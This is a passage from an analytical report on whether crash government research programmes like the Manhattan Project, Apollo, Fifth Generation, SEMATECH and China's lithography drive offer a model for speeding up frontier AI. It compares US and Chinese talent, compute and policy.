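Kantor and Whalley found that the wider benefits of the space race were much smaller. NASA hired companies that were already strong, so a simple comparison would have credited NASA with growth that would have happened anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out which skills spaceflight required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for similar language, to identify industries in particular counties that already had those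 skills. Using data from 86 urban counties between 1947 and 1992, they compared the later growth of these industries with that of other industries and counties.

The industries that benefited from NASA's money grew by 35% to 50%, according to an interview with Kantor and Whalley in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But they didn't become noticeably more productive, and the growth didn't spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, whereas Florida State University (2026) puts the usual figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents.

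The 30-cent figure is sensitive to the method. In the 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley estimated $1.60, about the same as the estimates for other government spending in the studies they used for comparison. Their data also cover only manufacturing and leave out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres. Advances in computer simulation or digital communications could have helped other parts of the economy without appearing in the results.

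Neither estimate measures how much sooner Apollo got people to the Moon. Whalley argues the public should judge such a programme by the value of completing its mission, and Kantor says Apollo sped up the development of existing ideas without producing much new knowledge. The study is a reason not to justify a crash programme by its by-products, but it doesn't show that such programmes fail to reach their goals sooner.

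The contrast with OSRD may come from how widely each agency spread its money. OSRD supported work in many fields, whereas NASA's ten largest contractors received nearly 70% of its contract spending in 1965. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't prove that breadth of funding caused the contrast.

### Is frontier AI a new Manhattan Project?

American officials have compared AI to the bomb for several years. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The White House has also linked the wartime project to its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science.

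Supporters of the comparison want the same urgency, scale and central direction. *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that the leading AI companies will merge under government leadership and that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. It argues that start-ups can't protect their secrets from foreign spies. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes a less drastic version, in which the government brings public and private talent together around AI infrastructure.

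The bomb programme partly supports the case for urgency. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited money for a project they knew next to nothing about, so rising costs didn't delay it. But the project was originally rushed for fear of a German bomb, and Germany had no serious programme to build one. A government can misjudge its rivals in AI just as badly, and a crash programme meant to beat rivals may prompt them to compete.

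Scale is a weaker argument for a crash programme now, because private companies already spend far more than the old programmes did. A new Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP would cost roughly $130 billion a year, about an eighth of what the AI industry already invests. In 1942 hardly anyone but the government was paying for work on atomic bombs, so progress depended almost entirely on its money.

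Central direction has a mixed record. The American programmes each had one authority setting priorities and succeeded, while the divided Soviet Moon programme failed. But the Manhattan Project succeeded partly because it pursued several technical routes at once, and merging AI companies could reduce the number of routes. Army control also failed to keep the bomb secret. Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside one of the most closely guarded laboratories in the world, so it seems unlikely that nationalization alone would protect AI research.

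Critics object that companies, not governments, now control AI. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) observes that the main developers, intellectual property and investment are all private. Gibbons worries that individual chief executives decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people.

A crash programme can rely on private companies. They ran many of the bomb's factories and employed about nine tenths of the people working for NASA in 1965. But the government planned their work in detail, as the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out. An AI programme would have to buy that control from companies with their own plans and shareholders, or take it by law. It would also be harder to stop. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan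 Project would not have caused a stock-market crash.

AI's commercial origins are a bigger problem for the comparison. *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026), the Arabic version of a Financial Times article, traces today's systems to the technology and business of search engines and online advertising. The bomb and the Moon landing had only one customer, the government, and neither would have arrived nearly as soon without it. AI companies have paying customers and would keep improving their models without a state programme. The years those programmes saved are therefore a poor guide to how many a government could save in AI.

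AI also lacks a single end point. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them home. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with American energy research after the oil crisis of 1973, which aimed for cheap, clean and secure energy all at once. That research cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 prices, more than either of the other programmes, and people generally consider it less successful. A government could give an AI programme a clearer target, such as a system that can carry out a research project without supervision. But reaching it first would not end the race. After building atomic bombs, the United States and the Soviet Union went straight on to hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles.

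## What happened when governments organized research in computing, AI and chips?

In the 1980s, Japan and the United States each ran a programme to build intelligent machines. The US government then joined its chipmakers in trying to catch up with Japanese manufacturing. China has since put thousands of engineers to work on the machines that print advanced chips. These four programmes are closer in subject to frontier AI than the atomic bomb and the Moon landing are, but none has succeeded as clearly.

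| | Period | Government money | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | About 100 engineers at the central institute | Fast machines that no company would sell |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | No reliable figure | Useful parts, but no general machine intelligence |
| SEMATECH (US) | 1987–1996 | About $100 million a year | Partly staff on loan from member companies | US chipmaking recovered, for disputed reasons |
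| Advanced lithography (China) | Since about 2019 | No reliable figure | Thousands of engineers | A prototype, but no reported chips |

### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), MITI wanted to boost the country's computer industry by building large parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors, and using them for AI.

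*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion and its workforce at around 100 young engineers. Computer companies lent these engineers to a new institute called ICOT. The budget comes to about $417,000 per engineer per year, far more than a young engineer earned. Much of the work took place inside the companies, so the total workforce was larger than 100.

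At the start, MITI bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, a program in Prolog, the best-known logic language, can find anyone's grandparents from a list of parents and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, without step-by-step instructions.

Prolog proved hard to run in parallel. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it undoes its latest steps and tries another path. When hundreds of processors run at once, some may already have used results that another must undo. The researchers therefore dropped this backtracking and built the project around a new language, KL1.

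By 1992, ICOT had parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports that some programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on one processor. *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* gives a speed of 100 million logical inferences (steps of deduction) per second, the bottom of the project's original target range, and ranks the work with the best in the world.

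The project had met a target that anyone could test, but it was the wrong target, because a machine that deduces quickly is still of little use if people have to write down all its knowledge by hand. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) argues that MITI's strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that a specialized machine had little time to pay for itself.

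More engineers would probably not have changed this result. They might have finished the same machines sooner, but the machines would still have lacked buyers.

Choosing neural networks instead might not have helped much either. Chip density grew about 35% a year, so the chips of 2012, when AlexNet succeeded, held roughly 8,000 times as many transistors as those of 1982. A Japanese neural-network project in the 1980s could have trained good researchers and found useful methods, but it would have lacked the computing power to show what those methods could do.

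### What the Fifth Generation left behind

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project by arguing that it was always meant to provide basic research for the international community, not to make industry more competitive. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose given in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*. Nakamura and Shibuya are right, though, that sales are a poor measure of basic research.

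The stronger defence is that the project circulated researchers. Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, so ideas moved slowly between companies. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that a temporary institute staffed by borrowed researchers was an effective way to overcome this, and that the knowledge it created spread. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* adds that the engineers took research experience back to their companies after three years, and that Japanese researchers became much better connected to colleagues abroad. The benefit of circulating people would have been smaller in a country where researchers already moved freely, as they do between American AI companies.

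The same evaluation criticizes MITI for fixing the project's length, phases and milestones in advance, as if it were an industrial development project. ICOT describes a more flexible process, in which managers planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one. Both accounts can be true, since managers could revise the plan for the next stage but remained committed to logic programming for ten years.

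Treleaven judges in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main impact outside Japan was on how governments organized research. In Europe, for example, companies and universities had previously had very little contact. The United States responded to Japan's attempt to take the lead with a larger programme of its own.

### Strategic Computing

The American programme came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA saw computing power as the main limit on AI and wanted machines thousands of times faster than those available. Adding programmers would not have been enough to produce such machines.

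DARPA planned to advance several technologies together. Better chips would make new kinds of parallel computer possible, those computers would run more capable AI software, and the software would go into military systems. Issues in Science and Technology lists three of these systems: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy.

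Two of DARPA's leaders disagreed about whether to promise such specific products. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought technology too uncertain for anyone to name its uses in advance. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, was willing to name them, and he sold the programme to Washington. The products gave DARPA something to test but also committed it to deadlines that depended on inventions nobody had made yet.

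The robotic vehicle shows how hard those deadlines were to meet. In a 1985 demonstration, it steered by camera along about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. Shadows and changes in light could cause it to make errors, and DARPA ended the project a few years later without a vehicle the Army could use.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the programme's history as a failure to connect its parts. The teams building applications had deadlines to meet, so they often bought commercial computers instead of waiting for the new ones. The new computers then developed separately from the AI software they were supposed to run. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready for so much money and cut its funding heavily. By the early 1990s, DARPA had shifted its attention to fast computers for scientific calculation, and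 the goal of machine intelligence had faded.

Several of the parts were valuable on their own. DARPA money helped a start-up build the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors. DARPA also funded Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon University program that could recognize about 1,000 words of continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. It supported MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have small batches of their own chip designs made cheaply. At Carnegie Mellon, work on robotic vehicles led in 1989 to a small neural network that learned to steer from a human driver's example.

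DARPA could keep these successes because it had funded many companies and universities taking different approaches. MITI's researchers had fewer alternatives when interest in logic programming declined. DARPA had also set targets that a team could clearly meet or miss, such as a vocabulary of 1,000 words. There was no such test for "machine intelligence", so supporters and sceptics could always disagree about whether the programme was failing or needed more time.

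In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen contrasts the programme with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed in the same years with almost no money. He wonders what would have happened if DARPA had spent its billion on networking instead. But the web ran on the internet, whose basic rules Kahn had helped design at DARPA in the 1970s. Berners-Lee needed so little money partly because a government had already paid for the network.

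### Did SEMATECH rescue American chipmaking?

SEMATECH had a narrower goal, to improve American chip manufacturing. American companies were losing the chip market to Japan, whose factories made chips more reliably. In 1987, 14 of the leading US producers formed SEMATECH as a joint research organization, with about $100 million a year from the federal government and a similar amount from the members. The members sent some of their own engineers to work there, so SEMATECH mostly gathered existing researchers and did little to increase their number.

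SEMATECH's main technical target was to show by 1993 that American equipment could make chips with features 0.35 micrometres wide, and it did so on time. That same year, the United States overtook Japan as the largest producer of chips.

Many people credited SEMATECH, but other changes also helped American companies. The yen had risen sharply since 1985, making Japanese chips more expensive abroad. A 1986 trade agreement limited cheap Japanese exports. South Korean companies took much of the market for memory chips, Japan's strongest product, while demand grew for the processors that Intel made.

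In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tried to separate SEMATECH's effect from these causes by comparing its members with other American chip companies, which faced the same exchange rate. They tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. It might have committed its members to spend more on research that also benefited other companies, or let them share results and avoid duplicating research. Only the first would justify a subsidy, because companies tend to underinvest in research that helps their rivals, whereas companies that save money by sharing have a good reason to fund SEMATECH themselves.

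The evidence favours sharing, since members cut their own research spending by roughly $300 million a year relative to non-members. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, describes this effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. Comparing members with non-members could also understate SEMATECH's benefits, because equipment makers that improved their machines with its help could sell them to non-members too.

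SEMATECH gave up its federal funding after 1996 and continued with money from its members. Later American and Japanese research groups also relied only on company funding. SEMATECH was therefore probably useful, but it doesn't show that a government can restore a country's lead by paying for more research.

The sharing result is relevant to proposals to merge AI companies' research teams. If two companies stop running the same experiments, they free up researchers and compute without recruiting anyone. Whether this speeds up progress depends on how they use what they save, and SEMATECH's members seem to have kept part of their savings instead of putting it all into more research.

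One of SEMATECH's failures was in lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. SEMATECH helped the American company GCA develop a competitive lithography machine. But chipmakers had already built their production around Japanese machines and had little reason to risk changing. GCA found too few customers and closed in 1993.

### China's drive to build its own lithography machines

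The Dutch company ASML later came to dominate lithography. It is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows them to print the finest circuits. These machines cost around $250 million each. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML has never sold one to a customer there.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine had produced EUV light since early 2025 but had not yet made a working chip. The report relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the project, who said that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, was coordinating companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers in total.

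The engineers who mattered most were a much smaller group of former ASML employees. Reuters' sources said that copying the company's machines would have been nearly impossible without them. In 2019 China began an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad, offering help with buying a home and signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Some recruits in Shenzhen worked under false names. Like the German chemists in the United States, these engineers brought knowledge that local researchers lacked.

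Inexperienced people were useful too. About 100 recent graduates took apart components of lithography machines and tried to put them back together. A camera above each desk recorded their work, and they received a bonus if they succeeded. This work is easy to divide, because one graduate can study a valve while another studies a motor. It is also easy to check whether a reassembled part works. Few tasks in frontier AI research are as easy to divide.

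Secrecy probably wasted some of this labour, because teams that don't know about each other's work are likely to solve the same problem twice. Huawei kept its teams apart, and one of Reuters' sources said the teams didn't know what the others were working on.

The team would have been short of parts however many engineers it had. An EUV machine focuses its light with extremely precise mirrors, which take months to make and which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. The team salvaged parts from older ASML equipment and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer.

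ASML had already shown that one technical route worked, so China did not have to gamble on an unproven one. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that success was "just a question of timeline". MITI and DARPA had no proven route to machine intelligence.

### How far behind is China?

Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. If China took the same 18 years, it would reach that point in 2043.

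*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will be making chips on a large commercial scale. Its starting estimate is the late 2030s. China can learn from ASML's choices and has strong state support, but ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. A factory must also test a new machine for a long time before using it in production, and a larger workforce can do little to shorten that step.

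News since the prototype has been mixed. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of the parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production. Its output of 15 watts is about 6% of the 250 watts that ASML's machines needed for commercial use.

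Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. They also gave reasons to discount Chinese announcements of progress. State-backed projects have to show results and attract further money, and Beijing may hope to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

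China has made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses light of a longer wavelength. The most capable, called immersion machines, place water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern, and can make fairly advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026) reported that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun producing immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. At the 2027 rate, China would need nine years to build as many DUV machines as it imported between 2021 and 2024.

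Aishengna got this far partly by absorbing teams from two existing lithography companies, so it brought together engineers already in the field as well as adding new ones. Its machines still need testing and remain well behind ASML's. The Chinese lithography industry also depends on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the country's flagship DUV machine uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

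Huawei's most important contribution may be finding customers for Chinese equipment makers. It invests in these companies, tests a machine on its own production lines and helps get others into the factories of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. GCA had the American government's support but no customer willing to work through a new machine's faults. Export controls have made such customers easier to find in China, because chipmakers there can no longer count on buying foreign machines.

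These machines matter for frontier AI because China can make fewer advanced chips without them. Its most advanced factories work at what the industry calls 7 nanometres, which TSMC reached in 2018. TSMC now makes chips at 2 nanometres. If Chinese AI researchers are short of compute, a skilled engineer might eventually do more for Chinese AI by improving lithography than by joining an AI company. But even the optimistic date for a few working EUV chips is 2030, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher in March 2028.

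## What are the United States and China mobilizing now?

The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a national contest, but neither has centred its plans on recruiting frontier AI researchers. American programmes mostly bring technologists into government or help scientists in other fields use AI. China's government focuses mainly on chips and on spreading AI through the economy.

| | Began | What it mainly adds |
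|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | November 2025 | Money, computing power and AI tools for other sciences |
| Tech Force (US) | December 2025 | About 1,000 technologists in government |
| AI talent reserve (US) | June 2026 | Outside experts whom the government can call on |
| New whole-nation system (China) | 2022 in its current form | Money and coordination for chips and other core technologies |
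| AI+ (China) | 2024 | Wider use of AI in industry, science and public services |
| AI degrees (China) | 2018 | Graduates, some of whom will do AI research |

### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress and reports on what trade with China means for national security, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations in November 2024 was a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". AGI here means a system that matches or beats people at every mental task.

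The commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give AI top priority for supplies. These measures would send money and equipment to existing companies, which might use some of the money to hire. But the commission did not ask for a particular number of new researchers, so its plan was closer to giving existing researchers more compute than to mobilizing new ones.

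### Genesis is mostly for other sciences

A year later, President Trump used the same comparison for a different programme. In his executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to scientific discovery. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data, and AI models and agents into one platform that researchers can share.

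Under the order, the energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the mission to work on. The priority areas were manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. Building more capable general AI systems was not one of them, although better semiconductors could eventually help frontier AI, and the order's introduction also promises faster "AI development".

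The order also provides for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, with places at the national laboratories, but does not specify how many. Trainees would learn to use AI in a field such as materials science. That could make them better materials scientists without increasing the number of people working to improve general models.

The early awards fit the order's priorities. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed 278 projects selected under a $293 million call for applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear facilities cheaper to build and run. The teams also get access to companies' AI models and the national laboratories' computing.

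In October, the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will simulate a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements. Another project will design microchips, which is closer to computing, but the chips are for use in extreme cold, radiation and space.

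These announcements are evidence of spending, but not yet of faster science. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports a goal of doubling American scientific productivity within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity in the US economy has fallen by about 5% a year since 1930. The order does not define productivity, but it requires yearly reports on scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Publications are the easiest of these to count and the least informative.

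The mission is also small beside the AI industry. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) puts its cost at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing. Anthropic alone spent nearly twice that on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The $5 billion also may not all be extra money for research. LawAI, which researches AI law, points out that an executive order can't create new funding, so the full plan depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Zhang that reports of his office diverting other research funds to it were wrong. If money did move from other science budgets, the loss of work those budgets would have supported would offset some of the mission's gains.

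A smaller programme may do more for AI research itself. The National Science Foundation, the main government funder of basic research outside medicine, is setting up a centre to give more researchers the computing power they need to develop AI (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). University researchers seldom have enough chips to test ideas at a large scale, so the centre could make people already in the field more productive. They would still have far less compute than researchers at the leading companies.

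### A reserve of experts

The American plan that sounds most like mobilization is a reserve of AI experts, which Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the government's personnel office 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government, who would help with AI security problems when needed. The memorandum doesn't specify the reserve's size, budget or terms of service.

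A reserve of this kind would not speed up frontier research and might slow it slightly, because the most useful members would probably come from AI companies. An engineer who spends two months examining a cyberattack for the government does two months less research. In a crisis, the government may reasonably consider the engineer's help worth the lost research time.

The rest of the memorandum is also more about using AI than inventing it. Agencies are to adopt the best commercial models quickly and adapt them for military and intelligence work. Officials had 90 days to plan how to provide enough computing power for national security users, including in new secure facilities. Researchers could use some of that computing power for experiments, but that is not its stated purpose.

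Similar ideas have made little progress. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Will Trump’s AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* refers to one of them, the National Digital Reserve Corps, whose members would have worked for the government for at least 30 days a year. Members of Congress introduced bills to create the corps in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law.

Even with plenty of volunteers, the reserve would face practical obstacles. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months and the highest clearances can take more than a year. The reserve can therefore respond quickly to a crisis only if the government clears its members beforehand. Past drug use may disqualify some candidates. Many AI experts also own shares or options in their employers, which can create a conflict of interest, and few would want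 to sell them for a short government job.

Ordinary government hiring has been modest too. President Biden's AI Talent Surge brought in about 250 people in the year from October 2023, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* describes a recruitment drive that used a single website for applications and aimed, among other things, to reduce bias in AI systems. These recruits helped agencies use and oversee AI.

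Trump's Tech Force is about four times as large. The Washington Times (2025) reported plans for roughly 1,000 specialists, mostly early in their careers, to spend two years working on problems such as outdated data systems and online public services. The Office of Personnel Management announced the programme as a way to modernize the federal government. Even if all 1,000 were frontier researchers, they would number only about a tenth of the combined staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

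In September 2026, Trump also suggested an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, the newest branch of the US military. He gave few details of its mission or powers (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*), so it is too early to count it as an addition to research.

### Who may work in the United States

Immigration rules could change the number of AI researchers in the United States more than any of these programmes, because so many people in the field grew up abroad. The government's 2025 National Security Strategy warned that global talent "undercuts American workers", but in August 2026 the White House promised in a new science strategy to attract and keep the best foreign researchers in fields critical to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

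In September 2025, however, Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on new H-1B applications for workers abroad. The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled employees. Since February 2026, the lottery for these visas has also favoured people with higher wages for their occupation and region.

The new lottery probably helps frontier companies, because they pay so well, and it doesn't affect universities, which are exempt. The charge is harder on universities than on companies. Anthropic spends an average of roughly $100,000 per employee per month on personnel, so the charge would add about a month's cost to a new hire. A postdoc typically earns less than $100,000 a year, so a university might decide not to hire one who needs an H-1B, though some postdocs can come on other visas. Universities train many of the researchers whom companies later hire, so the charge could reduce companies'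 supply of recruits in several years, even if they can easily pay it now.

### China's whole-nation system

Under China's "whole-nation system", the Communist Party chooses a goal and directs ministries, institutes and companies towards it. Chinese leaders trace the approach to Two Bombs, One Satellite. In 2022 the Party leadership approved a new version of the system for core technologies. It is supposed to combine central direction with market competition.

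China's main target is the equipment that AI depends on. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" in integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The proposals covered AI separately and emphasized using it throughout the economy. Spending follows a similar pattern. The third round of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), while a national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan. These funds invest over many years and alongside other state money, so the comparison is only a rough guide to priorities.

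This system has brought thousands of engineers together to work on lithography machines. The state is less directly involved in developing AI models. China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, which began in online shopping. Z.ai started at Tsinghua University and has taken investment from city governments. Local governments also give companies vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power, but the companies mostly choose their own researchers and experiments.

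AI+ promotes the use of what these companies build. Premier Li Qiang announced the initiative in March 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published detailed plans in August 2025. The goal is for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plans cover science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. They also call for better basic models, more computing power and more training, so AI+ includes frontier research, but its numerical targets are for adoption.

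### Is Beijing racing for something else?

Some analysts conclude that China's government cares more about the economic benefits of AI than about building the most capable system first. One piece of evidence is that Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That could be a sound strategy. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies widely, which were not always the ones that invented them.

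China is also interested in the frontier. DeepSeek has said that its aim is AGI, and the city of Beijing has supported an institute for general AI since 2020. Adoption and frontier research help each other, since customers supply revenue and reveal where models fail, but they also compete for chips. A chip being used to answer factory managers' questions can't be used to test a new training method, and this conflict is sharper in a country with fewer chips.

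Chinese developers describe the same problem. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute than leading rivals. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

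Lin's complaint fits the estimates of national compute, and DeepSeek's explanation fits what researchers know about how training compute affects models. Still, companies have some incentive to blame chips for their shortcomings, because chips are outside their control. Liang also described problems that recruitment alone would not solve, saying that Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organize concentrations of talented people to produce new ideas.

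### Degrees at home, recruits from abroad

China is clearly adding people in its universities. In the first round of approvals, for 2018, the education ministry let 35 universities offer an undergraduate degree in AI. By 2025, more than 500 offered one. Leading universities are also growing slightly. Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University each planned 150 extra undergraduate places in 2025 across strategic subjects that included AI.

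Most of these graduates will probably use AI in other industries. The few who become frontier researchers will also take years to train, since a student who entered in 2025 finishes a first degree in 2029. But students in the first AI programmes began graduating around 2022, and some already work on Chinese models.

China recruits abroad too. Since 2008 it has offered scientists money and laboratories to come or return, first through the Thousand Talents programme and later through less publicized ones. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer. The visa took effect less than two weeks after the $100,000 American charge, but the language and the limited path to permanent residence probably make China a harder choice for many foreigners. Chinese researchers returning from the United States are likely to matter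 more than foreigners who come on the new visa.

### How many AI researchers does each country have?

Counts of AI researchers differ even on which country has more. In 2025 Digital Science, a British research-data company, counted about 30,000 active AI researchers in China and 10,000 in the United States. The same year, the Chinese company Dongbi Data counted about 52,000 in China and 63,000 in the United States. The results depend on which papers count as AI and how often a person must publish to qualify. Both methods miss people at companies who publish nothing, including many who build frontier models.

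Another approach is to count only researchers whose papers pass a demanding review. MacroPolo, a former American think tank that studied China, counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top 20% of the field.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from the country, 2019 | 20% | 29% |
| First degree from the country, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
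| Working in the country, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Working in the country, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Working in the country, roughly the top 2% of the field, 2022 | 57% | 12% |

China educated far more of these researchers than the United States did, but more of them worked in the United States than in China, especially among the very best. The American lead was shrinking quickly, and if both countries' shares had kept changing at the same pace, more of these researchers would have been working in China than in the United States by 2024. That projection is an extrapolation from only two surveys, which aren't enough to establish a steady trend.

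These figures are also old. The 2022 conference opened two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and frontier companies have since hired heavily and published less of their best work. A person's first degree doesn't establish their nationality, either. Most of DeepSeek's staff had never studied or worked abroad, which suggests that China now keeps more of the people it trains.

Chinese researchers already in America have mostly stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, followed up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. This is compatible with China's growing share, which may come mainly from young people who never leave. If so, a recruitment drive aimed at established researchers in the United States would miss most of the change.

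### How many chips for each researcher?

The difference in compute is larger and better established. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has about seven times as much compute delivered since 2022 as China. They count chips by location, so China's total excludes those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Smuggled chips are hard to include, and Chinese chips may do less useful work than their specifications suggest because their software is less mature. American rules on which chips Nvidia may sell to China have also changed several times since 2022.

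Combined with MacroPolo's figures for 2022, this estimate implies that the United States has almost five times as much compute per leading researcher as China. The two sources cover different years, and neither isolates people or chips at the frontier, so the true ratio could be quite different. The estimated ratio still gives a sense of what each country would gain by adding people or chips. The table uses the earlier formula for research effort, assuming that American researchers and compute are in balance, that the two have equal weights and that σ is 0.5.

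| | Gain in effort from twice the researchers | Gain in effort from twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 33% |
| China | 9% | 71% |

If σ were 1, every figure in the table would be 41%, so the contrast depends on people and compute being hard to substitute for each other. But no plausible value of σ makes researchers the better purchase for China, so its heavy state spending on chips would make sense even if the government's only goal were progress at the AI frontier.

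### The surge is in the companies

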